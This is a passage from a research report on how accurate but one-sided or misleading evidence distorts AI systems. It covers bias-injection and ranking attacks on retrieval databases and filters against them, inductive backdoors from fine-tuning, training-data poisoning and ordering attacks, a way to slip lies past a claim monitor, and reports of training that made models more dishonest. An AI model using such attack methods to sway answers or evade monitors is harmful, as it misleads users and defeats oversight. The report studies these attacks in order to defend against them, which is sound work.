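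These gains are weaker evidence of good judgement than they seem. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Since 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, a model that never accepted any claim would have been right 66.4% of the time. With the monitor's help, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, and each scored lower on the feeds with real names.

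A model's accuracy could also have risen a great deal just because the model became more reluctant to accept claims. A model that accepted three-quarters of all claims, whether true or not, would be 41.8% accurate. If it then accepted none, its accuracy would rise by 24.6 points, though it would be no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. The warning encouraged such reluctance because it told the model to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" when the posts only suggested the claim. The researchers recommend testing support judgements separately from final decisions to show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from reluctance.

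The monitor's most important limit is that it counts a conclusion as supported only when a single post proves it. Suppose one post reports that the gunmen killed a man in the lobby on their way in, and another that they killed Merabet in the street after they came out. Together, these posts prove that Merabet was not the first victim. But neither proves it alone, so the monitor would classify both as suggestive and raise an alarm about a sound conclusion. Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reader has to compare altitude readings from different times to infer that a plane descended rapidly.

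This was common in the researchers' own data. The feeds for true claims pushed towards their claims almost as strongly as the misleading feeds did, but only 38.8% of them contained a post that the classifier recognised as proof. The alarm could therefore have gone off for up to 61% of them. The researchers have proposed, but not built, a version that would identify each premise of an argument, link it to the post that supports it, and check the steps in between.

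The monitor also treats every post as accurate. If someone falsely posted "Merabet was the first person killed", that single post would count as proof and silence the alarm. Someone willing to lie can therefore get past the monitor more easily than someone who posts only true statements, unless another check catches the lie.

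## Accurate but one-sided documents in retrieval

In the rumour experiments, the researchers chose which posts each model received. Many deployed systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program selects documents and the model receives only those. Developers use RAG because a model's training data goes out of date and users can look up the documents behind an answer. It also gives anyone who can add documents to the database some influence over the answers, even if every document is accurate.

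### How five passages reach the model

Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder converts each passage in the database into a vector, which is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the encoder converts it in the same way, and a second program, the retriever, compares it with the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

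Sim(*q*, *d*) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖),

where **q** and **d** are the vectors of the question and the passage. If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage at (0.8, 0.6), but only 0.60 to one at (1, 0).

The retriever selects the *k* passages most similar to the question and puts them in the prompt with it. Long prompts are slow to process and may contain distracting material, so *k* is often as low as five. Operators often tell the model to answer from those passages alone, although its training can still affect the answer.

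Suppose people ask an AI system whether their city should ban cars from its centre. The database has six passages in favour and six against, with similarities to the question of between 0.60 and 0.82. The retriever gives the model the top five, of which three are in favour and two against. A campaign group then adds ten more passages in favour. All ten are accurate, and each addresses the question so directly that its similarity is above 0.82, so the top five now all come from this group. The model receives none of the six opposing passages, although they still make up 27% of the 22 passages on the subject. If the retriever had picked five of the 22 at random, it would have missed the opposing side only 17% of the time, so the ranking matters more here than the number of passages on each side.

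Nobody altered an existing record, so the hashes of the original twelve passages still match, and the group can sign the ten it added. A hash of the whole database would change, but it changes whenever anyone adds a document. A proof that the search omitted nothing would also succeed, because the five passages it returned are the most similar ones.

The model is in much the same position as Milgrom's buyer, who could take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman chose which observations to present, whereas the campaign group supplies so many suitable passages that the retriever selects them.

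### How far the answers move

Wu and Saxena (2025) tested this kind of attack in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses* and later renamed it epistemic bias injection. Their attacker can add passages but cannot read, change or delete existing ones, and has no access to the encoder or the model's parameters. Anyone who can publish a web page that the system indexes has this much access.

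The added passages are closely relevant to the question, all favor the same side, and contain no obvious falsehoods or hidden instructions that a filter could catch. About three-quarters of them were both more relevant to the question and more one-sided than the ordinary passages.

To measure how far a text leans, the researchers start with eight sample passages that express different views on the question. They find the direction in which the vectors of these passages vary most, which should run roughly from one side of the dispute to the other. If **u** is a vector of length 1 in that direction and E(*d*) is the encoder's vector for a text *d*, the text's polarization score is

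PS(*d*) = **u** · E(*d*).

The effect of an attack is the distance between the scores of the answers with and without it:

ΔPS = |PS(answer with attack) − PS(answer without attack)|.

For example, an answer that goes from 0.06 to −0.02 has moved by 0.08, or 133% of its original distance from zero. The results below give this movement as a percentage of the average distance from zero before the attack.

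The main test used 452 open-ended questions, 4,662 Wikipedia pages and *k* = 5. For each question, the researchers added one, five or ten passages leaning one way, then did the same with passages leaning the other way. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Each range in the table covers both directions.

| Passages added | Share of the five places they took | Movement of the answers |
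|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19–20% | 67–92% |
| 5 | 92–93% | 125–203% |
| 10 | 97–98% | 132–203% |

A single added passage nearly always reached the top five. Five added passages took almost all of those places, and the share held by relevant ordinary passages fell from 64% to 6–7%. Adding another five made little difference because there were hardly any places left to take.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models tested, moved by only 36–40% with one added passage, compared with 67–100% for the two smaller models. With five or ten, it moved by 115–201%, about as much as the others. A better model may be able to discount one slanted passage among five, but it has little opposing evidence to weigh against five that agree. All three models shifted even though the prompt told them to think critically. They were released in or before April 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

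It is also hard to say what a 200% movement would mean to a reader, because the answers leaned only slightly to begin with. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, used newer models and a simpler measure. A separate model labelled each answer +1 if it supported a proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged these labels over 210 questions on controversial topics.

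The researchers added up to seven documents per topic, all on one side. Seven made up about 19% of a topic's pro-and-con documents. That was enough for Claude Opus 4.8's supporting answers to outnumber its opposing ones by 37 percentage points (an average of +0.373) when the added documents supported the proposals, and to trail them by about 33 points (−0.325) when the documents opposed the proposals. In a separate test with nothing added, the average was +0.043. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, also leaned towards the side the added documents supported.

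The added documents filled only 1.4 to 1.7 of the five places on average, so one-sided material can shift answers without displacing all the other documents.

### Fact-checking the added passages

A fact-checking filter that kept the better-supported passages would favour the attacker. Wu and Saxena ran the added and ordinary passages through WikiCheck, an automated fact-checker, one sentence at a time. In both kinds of passage, WikiCheck could not check about 70% of the sentences, either because they made no factual claim or because it lacked the evidence. Of the sentences it could check, it marked 73–79% as supported in the added passages and 63% in the ordinary ones.

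The checker's results are limited evidence that the added passages were true, because the checker probably makes many mistakes. It marked more than a third of the checkable sentences in ordinary passages as refuted. The researchers suggest that it rejects some true claims because they look false out of context. A language model wrote the added passages under instructions to be accurate, but some of the 21–27% of their checkable sentences that the checker rejected may be real errors.

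Yang and colleagues have better evidence on this point. Two people examined 252 of the 588 documents added in the study. After resolving disagreements, they judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims, were supported by their sources and clearly took a side.

Another common test checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. A one-sided answer drawn faithfully from one-sided passages will pass. *RAG-Stress* (2026) makes the same general point, that a model can be well grounded and still wrong. It produces the problem by editing a passage to support a false answer, whereas the campaign group's passages produce it without any editing.

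### A filter for passages that lean together

Wu and Saxena propose a filter called BiasDef, which ignores truth and looks at how the passages are distributed. It starts with the 4*k* most similar passages, so 20 when *k* is five, and gives each one a polarization score. It then tries different similarity cut-offs. At each one, it compares the scores of the passages above the cut-off with the scores of those below, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

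KL = Σ P(*i*) ln(P(*i*) / Q(*i*)).

Here P(*i*) is the proportion of passages above the cut-off whose scores fall in interval *i*, and Q(*i*) is the same proportion for passages below the cut-off. The divergence is zero when the two groups have the same score distribution and increases as the distributions differ more.

In the car ban example, with scores simplified to "for" and "against", the 20 candidates are the ten new passages and, say, five originals from each side. If the cut-off falls just below the ten new passages, everything above it is "for" and the rest are evenly split, so the divergence is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. If the cut-off is higher and includes only eight of the new passages, the divergence is 0.54. If it is lower and also includes one original from each side, the divergence is 0.41. The first cut-off gives the highest divergence, so the filter marks the ten new passages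 as suspect.

BiasDef next clears any suspect passages whose scores are close to those of the other passages, then adds to the remaining suspects any passages that closely resemble them. It removes all the suspects and gives the model the best five passages left. In this example, the model again receives three passages in favour of the ban and two against.

In the main experiment, which added five or ten passages, the BiasDef filter cut the added passages' share of the top five from 92–98% to 14–16%. The answers moved by 12–29% instead of 125–203%. On average, the filter reduced the movement by a factor of 2.7 to 8.8, depending on the model and the documents.

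When there is no attack, the filter reduces the share of places taken by relevant passages from 64% to 55%, probably because it searches for the sharpest divide whether or not an attacker created it.

It also depends on the added passages standing out. When the researchers added ten passages per question, about 10% of the added passages that were both more relevant and more slanted than ordinary ones got through, compared with about 32% of the rest. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness, since many filters rely on harmful passages looking unusual. The survey also found that research on protecting the database itself lags behind. Of the 64 attacks it reviewed, 42 work mainly by planting or changing content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defences work mainly at that stage.

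### When balance would mislead

The polarization score measures how far an answer has moved, not whether it has moved towards the truth. Suppose a database contains only outdated passages about a drug, and someone adds ten accurate reports of the trials that settled whether it works. The answer will move a long way, which will count as a large bias. BiasDef could well remove the reports, because they are highly relevant and all lean the same way. In the car example, the divergence would have been 0.69 whether the ten passages were propaganda or the best research available.

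The evidence on some questions strongly favors one answer. For example, large studies have repeatedly found that vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, are safe. The large majority of documents in a good database on HPV vaccine safety should therefore support that conclusion.

Yang and colleagues propose a quota as a defence. A small classifier sorts the retrieved documents by stance, and the model receives two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. If the top 20 results don't contain enough documents of some kind, the program searches down to rank 50. Suppose a search about vaccine safety returns 50 results, of which 47 report that the vaccines are safe, one is neutral and two allege serious harm. The quota gives the model both allegations and only two of the 47 reassuring documents. The allegations make up 4% of the search results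 but 40% of what the model receives, so the model may well conclude that experts are divided. The two documents might even be accurate, if they describe people who did fall ill after vaccination but for unrelated reasons.

Yang and colleagues designed the quota for questions with no widely accepted answer, and it worked well on them. Combined with an instruction to weigh the best evidence on each side, it moved Claude Opus 4.8's averages from +0.373 to +0.024 and from −0.325 to +0.019. The instruction alone moved them only to +0.256 and −0.291, because it cannot supply documents the retriever left out. With nothing added to the database, the quota and instruction together raised the rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed the rating for accuracy.

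The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which questions are contested before applying the quota. A user who asks whether a vaccine is safe is in large part asking whether experts seriously disagree.

Agreement among a model's sources may be a warning sign, but only if the model knows that the sources would otherwise disagree. The original car database was evenly split, so if stance had no effect on the ranking, the chance that all five places would go to passages in favour would be 6/792, or less than 1%. A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance that somebody had flooded the database with passages for the ban should raise that to 57% after seeing five out of five in favour. On HPV vaccine safety, however, five passages should agree even if nobody has flooded the database, and a model that distrusted agreement in general would be most suspicious of the best-established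 facts.

Counting passages is a poor way to weigh evidence because ten articles about one trial add little beyond the trial itself. The model has to account for which studies the passages draw on, how good those studies are, and whether the search would have found opposing studies if they existed.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a method that would help with part of this problem. For each claim in an answer, a program collects one set of passages that support the claim and another set that refute it, then marks the claim as supported or refuted, or abstains. This would make it harder to overlook an opposing passage that the model had been given. But the program draws both sets from passages the retriever has already fetched, so after the campaign group's additions it would find nothing against the car ban, even though six opposing passages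 are still in the database.

### Adding, ranking and citing

People use "cherry-picking" for at least three different faults in these systems, and an auditor would have to look in a different place for each.

An auditor cannot tell from the five retrieved passages that the campaign group added one-sided documents, but the database's provenance records might show that ten passages on one subject arrived in the same week from the same group. That would be an undercutting defeater, because each of the five passages would remain as credible as before but their agreement would no longer count for much. A group that published under ten different names would be harder to spot.

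A retriever can also rank one side's documents higher even when the database is balanced, and this may happen without anyone intending it. Wu and Saxena cite earlier research suggesting that retrievers tend to favour text written by language models, so a side that used AI more for its writing could gain an advantage. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the top results with the rest of the database.

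Attackers can exploit the ranking too. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered a small number of documents so that those on their chosen side would rank higher. They report that the opinions expressed in the answers shifted by 50% on average and users' views by 20%. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited documents to rank higher for many related questions on a topic. They report that users' opinions shifted by more than 16%.

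Attacks that change stored documents without permission breach data integrity, unlike the campaign group's additions. A hash recorded before the edit would expose the change, but one recorded afterwards would not. For example, a hash of a Wikipedia snapshot would not expose edits made just before the snapshot was taken. Gong and colleagues also give malicious Wikipedia editing as an example of a possible route of attack. Anyone may edit most Wikipedia pages, so it is debatable whether such a change is unauthorised, even if a hash detects it.

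Finally, a model may receive both sides and cite only the one that suits its answer. This is the easiest of these faults to check, because an auditor can compare the answer with the passages the model received. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public AI search and research tools, and counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. By this standard, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Copilot's equivalent. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Tools that listed many sources often left some of them uncited, which could make an answer look better supported than it was.

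These percentages don't show how often the models ignored opposing evidence they had found. The tools may have retrieved one-sided sources, and the wording of the questions favoured one answer, which could have influenced both the search and the reply. The tools are also more than a year old.

### Misleading results without an attacker

Ordinary search results can mislead a model even when nobody has tried to manipulate it. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed, about half of them true. They searched Google for Reddit posts related to each claim and gathered 16,331 documents. The people who wrote these posts were not trying to deceive an AI system.

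The researchers then asked five models, all from 2024 or earlier, whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the models had no documents, when they had five that a retriever picked from the collection, and when they had a single document that the researchers had labelled misleading.

| Model | No documents | Five retrieved documents | One misleading document |
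|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 57.6% | 30.6% |

All five models did worse with retrieval than without it, even though the prompt included a warning that the documents might be irrelevant or incorrect. With a misleading document, they did worse than a coin toss.

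That last result partly reflects how the researchers labelled the documents. They had GPT-4 judge each claim after reading a document and called the document misleading if the verdict was wrong, so they had selected documents already known to fool a model. The label also covers both false posts and true but selective ones. The results for five retrieved documents avoid the selection problem because the retriever searched the whole collection, but nearly three-quarters of that collection was irrelevant to the claims, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to distraction.

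In one example, a model had to judge a true claim about job growth in the 2000s. The retriever found a post with correct figures for 2024, when growth was lower, and the model rejected the claim. The figures were for the wrong year, but nobody had altered them or chosen them to deceive.

Fetching more documents does not necessarily help. The retriever returned a misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it supplied one document per claim, and at least one misleading document for 44.8% when it supplied five. Even so, three of the five models were slightly more accurate with five documents than with one, perhaps because the extra documents sometimes included a useful one.

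In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) found that documents containing misinformation made models' answers to health questions much less accurate. The models could stay accurate, however, if they also received helpful documents. The harmful documents were wrong, not merely selective, so the results may not carry over to accurate but one-sided documents. The results still suggest that a system should look for the best evidence against its answer, which is different from retrieving the same number of documents for each side.

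## Training on accurate records

Unlike retrieval, training leaves no short list of passages for an auditor to compare with an answer. For each passage, a program measures how poorly the model predicts each next word, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that it would have predicted better. The model may memorise some passages, but it mostly keeps the combined effect of all the adjustments, which reflects how often things occur in the text and which things occur together.

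### Beliefs without sources

Someone who learns that a newspaper invented its stories can drop the beliefs they got from it only if they remember which ones those are. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe language models as often "oblivious" to the sources of their knowledge. As a partial remedy, they attached an identifier to each document in a collection of invented biographies, and models learned to cite the right identifier reasonably well.

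Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *DebugLM* that finding the source of a model's response after ordinary training takes a lot of computation and can give unstable results. They instead labelled training examples by dataset, and their models then named the dataset behind a response with over 95% average accuracy. But there were only five datasets, and choosing among them is much easier than finding the one document behind a belief.

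Models keep some trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another. From the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell whether a person was in the first set or the last about 90% of the time. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, its accuracy fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Even knowing when a model learned something doesn't identify the source, because the model may learn from a tabloid and an encyclopedia in the same hour.

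### What writers leave out

Suppose a railway runs 1,000 trains, of which ten are late. The local newspaper mentions nine of the late trains and one punctual one, which carried a visiting minister. Every report is true, but a model that learns frequencies from the newspaper will estimate that 90% of trains are late, when the true figure is 1%.

Gordon and Van Durme drew attention to this reporting bias in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. Writers also leave out what everyone knows, so "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) adds that impossible events almost never appear in text. Models are therefore better at rejecting impossible events than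 at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Larger models have overcome some of this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that PaLM and GPT-3 judged the typical colours of objects much better than smaller models did. But size did not solve a similar problem with picture captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that people caption a photograph "at the game today!" without mentioning that it shows 37 people. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a huge collection, describe where things are relative to each other.

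The open models tested scored an average of 54 percentage points below humans on questions about position, number, time and negation, unless their training had targeted those skills. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this. Asking annotators for the missing information did help. Some existing instructions produced two to three times as many descriptions of number and position for the same pictures. These models are now old, but the finding suggests why size helps a model learn the colour of grass but not these skills. A larger model can make better use of scattered clues, but its training data must contain some.

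Gaps in the data also lead to errors when every document is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this mathematically for models that have learned to imitate a body of text. They imagine using the model to sort a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random errors, and derive a lower limit:

rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting.

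A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly should therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it generates. Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

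A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would imitate its training text poorly. Later training can teach it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers discourage this by judging models on tests that give credit for lucky guesses but none for abstaining.

### Nineteenth-century bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues gave language models further training (fine-tuning) on a small dataset of outdated bird names that people really used in the nineteenth century. The models then answered unrelated questions as if they were living in that century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) discusses the experiment and gives "what year is it?" as an example of a question that could reveal such an effect.

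The bird names were authentic, but they appeared without their date, as the Gdańsk photograph had. One explanation of what happened next is persona selection, the view that a model learns from its original training to imitate many kinds of writer, and that further training changes which kind it imitates. Old bird names are typical of a nineteenth-century writer, so the model adopts that writer's outlook along with the names.

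A Bayesian reader could make a similar inference by assuming the wrong reporting rule. Suppose that one text in 1,000 comes from the nineteenth century, and that such a text is ten times as likely as a modern one to use the old name for a given bird. If the names are independent evidence, three old names raise the probability of a nineteenth-century text to 50%, and five raise it to 99%. In fact, a modern researcher picked these names because they were old, and would have produced the same list in any year.

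Ye and colleagues list other possible explanations besides persona selection, including the geometry of the model's internal representations. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that two ways of training the same trait had different side effects. They regard this as a challenge to the strongest version of the persona theory.

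Such effects are hard to foresee by reading the data. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a side effect of training on each. The researchers were right in 63% of trials and a frontier model in 86%, where guessing would score 50%. The team had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so people may do better with ordinary ones. But ordinary data can also have harmful side effects. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that it had made the model more dishonest.

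Hunter and colleagues found that training models to have desirable traits can have unwelcome side effects. For example, training models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of such side effects had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual results. The results of the same training on other models predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.71.

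Some of this generalization is predictable, however. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. The relationship between the two rates followed roughly the same curve across models. For sycophancy, the rates were about equal, so a model that flattered users in 60% of its legal answers would do so in about 60% of its financial ones. This helps predict how far a known trait will spread, but it would not have helped anyone guess that training on bird names would bring out a nineteenth-century persona.

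### Twenty-four people and the Australian bushfires

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied what models learn when a correct number appears in a misleading claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users posted that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had reported legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

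The researchers wrote training passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They trained three copies of a small model on each version and asked each copy four questions, so every row of the table covers 12 answers. (The paper's appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas its main text mentions Qwen3.5.)

| What the training passages reported | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
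|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Neutral text only | 0% | 0% |

The passages in the second row are inaccurate because they report charges over alleged acts as arrests for arson. But they give the right number, so a fact-checker who compared only the figures with the police report would approve them. The models learned the false claim almost as often as they did when the number was also wrong. None of their 12 answers said the 24 people were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose, whereas at least half the answers did when the passages used the correct wording.

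In another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, excerpts from the real posts made up under 2% of the training text. Of the models' 36 answers, 15 stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the known false figure, 183. The other eight gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed them.

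Training on the corrected posts also caused errors. Afterward, models gave the wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, often 14 instead of 24. They gave a wrong number in 17 answers after training on the false posts and in only 2 after training on neutral text, probably because models trained on nothing about the charges seldom gave a number. The models were tiny, so larger ones may well reproduce the count more accurately.

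Removing a false belief can be harder than implanting it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The researchers then asked the models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four listed cities, and used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The picks were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For models that received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals, the picks were right 88.4% of the time.

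That result comes from three runs in which false statements replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared beside the true ones, corrected models were right 82.7% of the time. Still, a developer who discovers a bad source cannot assume that a correct answer to a direct question means the damage is gone.

### The order of the records

The order of training examples can also matter, because each adjustment starts from where the last one left the model. Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 5. One example pulls it halfway towards 10 and another halfway towards 0. Training in that order moves the parameter to 7.5 and then 3.75, while the opposite order moves it to 2.5 and then 6.25. Developers normally use much smaller steps and shuffle the examples so that these effects tend to cancel out.

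Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that someone who controls the order of training examples could make a model less accurate or teach it behaviour of their choosing, without altering any example. Each record would still match its hash. Signing the intended sequence would help, but Shumailov and colleagues note that developers rarely check that the shuffling is random.

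A later experiment found a more extreme difference. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained models on the same examples of arithmetic with remainders, presented in different orders. Accuracy on new problems reached 99.5% with two orders that stayed the same on every pass. With the standard practice of reshuffling the examples, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes, and another order prevented learning altogether. This is one independent researcher's work on an artificial task, so it does not show how much order affects large language models.

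### Bad generalisation and poor grounds

A critic could accept all these results but deny that they have anything to do with justification. On this view, the bird-name models' poor generalisation is an engineering fault, and nobody deceived the models or hid evidence from them.

But a belief that comes from an unreliable generalisation is poorly grounded on most accounts of justification. This is clearest for reliabilism, on which a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it leads to truth. The same follows from theories that focus on evidence, because a list of old bird names is no evidence about today's date. The list may be good evidence about when an unknown author lived, and the mistake is to apply that conclusion to the present. The models' original training also included plenty of modern text, so, like Ingrid, they had good evidence but based their belief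 on something else.

The critic might add that the models were only playing a part. Under this report's working definition, that depends on what else they do. A model that gives the year as 1850 but books a train for 2026 is inconsistent, as Walter was. If it also acts as though the year is 1850, it holds that belief.

The model that learned about trains from the newspaper is a harder case. Learning frequencies from examples is reliable when the examples are a fair sample, and nothing in the individual reports suggests that they aren't. If the model had been trained only on the newspaper, its belief that most trains are late might be reasonable, though false. But a real language model has also been trained on text about how newspapers tend to report the unusual, so it has a reason to distrust the frequencies it has learned, even though it can no longer tell which came from newspapers.

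## Search results that can be proved complete

In the cases so far, hashes and signatures could confirm each item that arrived but could not reveal what was missing. An engineer might reply that integrity checks simply need to cover whole answers as well as single records, so that a receiver could detect an omission as easily as an alteration. Database researchers have worked on this for more than twenty years and have largely succeeded for one kind of omission.

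*Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Results in Data Publishing* (Pang, Jain and colleagues, 2005) describes a data owner who hands a database to a publisher, which answers users' queries. Users trust the owner but not the publisher. An answer is authentic if every value in it came from the owner. In the paper's example, a manager asks for all employees who earn less than $10,000. There are three, earning $2,000, $3,500 and $8,010. If the publisher returns only the first and third, the answer is authentic but incomplete. Users also need the answer to be fresh, meaning it comes from the current version of the database.

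### How neighbours reveal a missing record

Suppose a public register holds the results of eight drug trials in date order: 12 January, 20 February, 9 March, 2 April, 18 May, 7 July, 30 August and 4 November. The registrar hashes each record to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. She then hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ is the hash of *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, and keeps pairing until one hash is left:

root = H(H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄), H(*h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)).

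This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any record changes the root, which the registrar signs.

A doctor's AI assistant now asks a server for every result from March to June. The right answer is records 3, 4 and 5. To prove that nothing is missing, the server also sends records 2 and 6, which fall just outside the range, and the hashes *h*₁ and *h*₇₈. The assistant can calculate the root from the five records and two hashes. If it matches the signed root, the five records are consecutive in the register. Record 2 is from February and record 6 is from July, so there can be no other record from March to June.

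If the server drops record 4 because the trial was negative, the assistant cannot calculate *h*₃₄ without *h*₄. The server could send *h*₄ alone, but that would reveal that a record is missing. If the server instead falsely presents records 3 and 5 as neighbours, the hashes combine differently and the root no longer matches. The server could build a new tree without record 4, but it cannot forge the registrar's signature on the new root.

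The proof stays small as the register grows. A tree over a million records has about 20 levels, so the server sends fewer than 40 extra hashes.

Pang and colleagues credit the use of neighbours to Devanbu and others, and point out two drawbacks. A neighbour may be a record that the user has no right to see, such as a senior colleague's salary. Their own method avoids this by proving that the next record falls outside the range without revealing its value. The earlier method also needs a separate tree for each sort order, so a tree in date order cannot prove that a list of negative results is complete unless the server sends the whole register.

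Completeness proofs can prevent the advocate who showed three positive results out of ten from hiding the other seven. If all ten trials are in the register, the receiver can ask for every trial of the treatment, and the server must return all ten or fail the check. This is close to the full disclosure that Milgrom's buyer could verify, but it covers only what is in the register.

The server could still answer from last year's tree, since the registrar signed that root too. To prevent this, she can sign the root together with the date every day, even when nothing has changed, and the assistant can reject older signatures. A new result could then stay hidden for about a day at most.

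### Records of what an AI agent did

The same problem arises for someone who wants to know everything an AI agent has done on their behalf. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a log of signed receipts for agents' actions. It describes how a search could miss a receipt, either because the operator withheld it or because it is in the log but missing from the separate index that the search uses. As one remedy, the operator could sign a statement that the search results are complete for a log of a stated size. This would not prove that they are complete, but the agent's owner could use the statement as evidence against the operator if a missing receipt turned up later. The owner could also download the whole log and search it.

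How much of a log a reader needs depends on the question. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026), a study of agents' memory, notes that if a reader has an unbroken log from its beginning through an entry dated after some cutoff, no event before the cutoff is missing. The reader can therefore count the earlier events. This inference does not work for arbitrary chunks of the log a retriever has picked out.

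The researchers also show that a context is insufficient by constructing a second possible history that would give the model exactly the same text but has a different correct answer. A model that reads this text may still answer correctly, but the text gives it no more reason to choose that answer than the other one.

### Proving a similarity search

The neighbour method does not carry over directly to retrieval-augmented generation. Each question ranks the passages differently, so nobody can sort them in advance.

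The client could repeat the search instead. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version in which the server sends the client every vector the search examined, with Merkle proofs. With vectors of 3,072 numbers, a single query required 77.6 MB of evidence. The paper's own system sends short commitments in place of the vectors and cuts transfer time by up to 99.2% compared with earlier methods.

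Two other systems, V3DB and Atlas, use zero-knowledge proofs, which let anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. This suits companies that do not want to reveal their collections.

In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the operator groups similar vectors into lists and publishes a commitment to this snapshot before answering questions. The commitment is a Merkle root plus one other hash. To answer a question, the operator finds the lists whose centres are closest to the question's vector, estimates the distance to every item in those lists, and returns the *k* items with the smallest estimates. If the client challenges the answer, the operator must prove that this procedure, run on the committed snapshot, gives exactly the items returned. The client's program checks the proof against the commitment, the question's vector and the returned items.

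One part of the proof prevents the operator from quietly removing a good candidate. The operator supplies the candidates in order of distance, and the proof checks that this ordered list has the same contents as the original one:

∏(α − *x*ᵢ) = ∏(α − *y*ᵢ).

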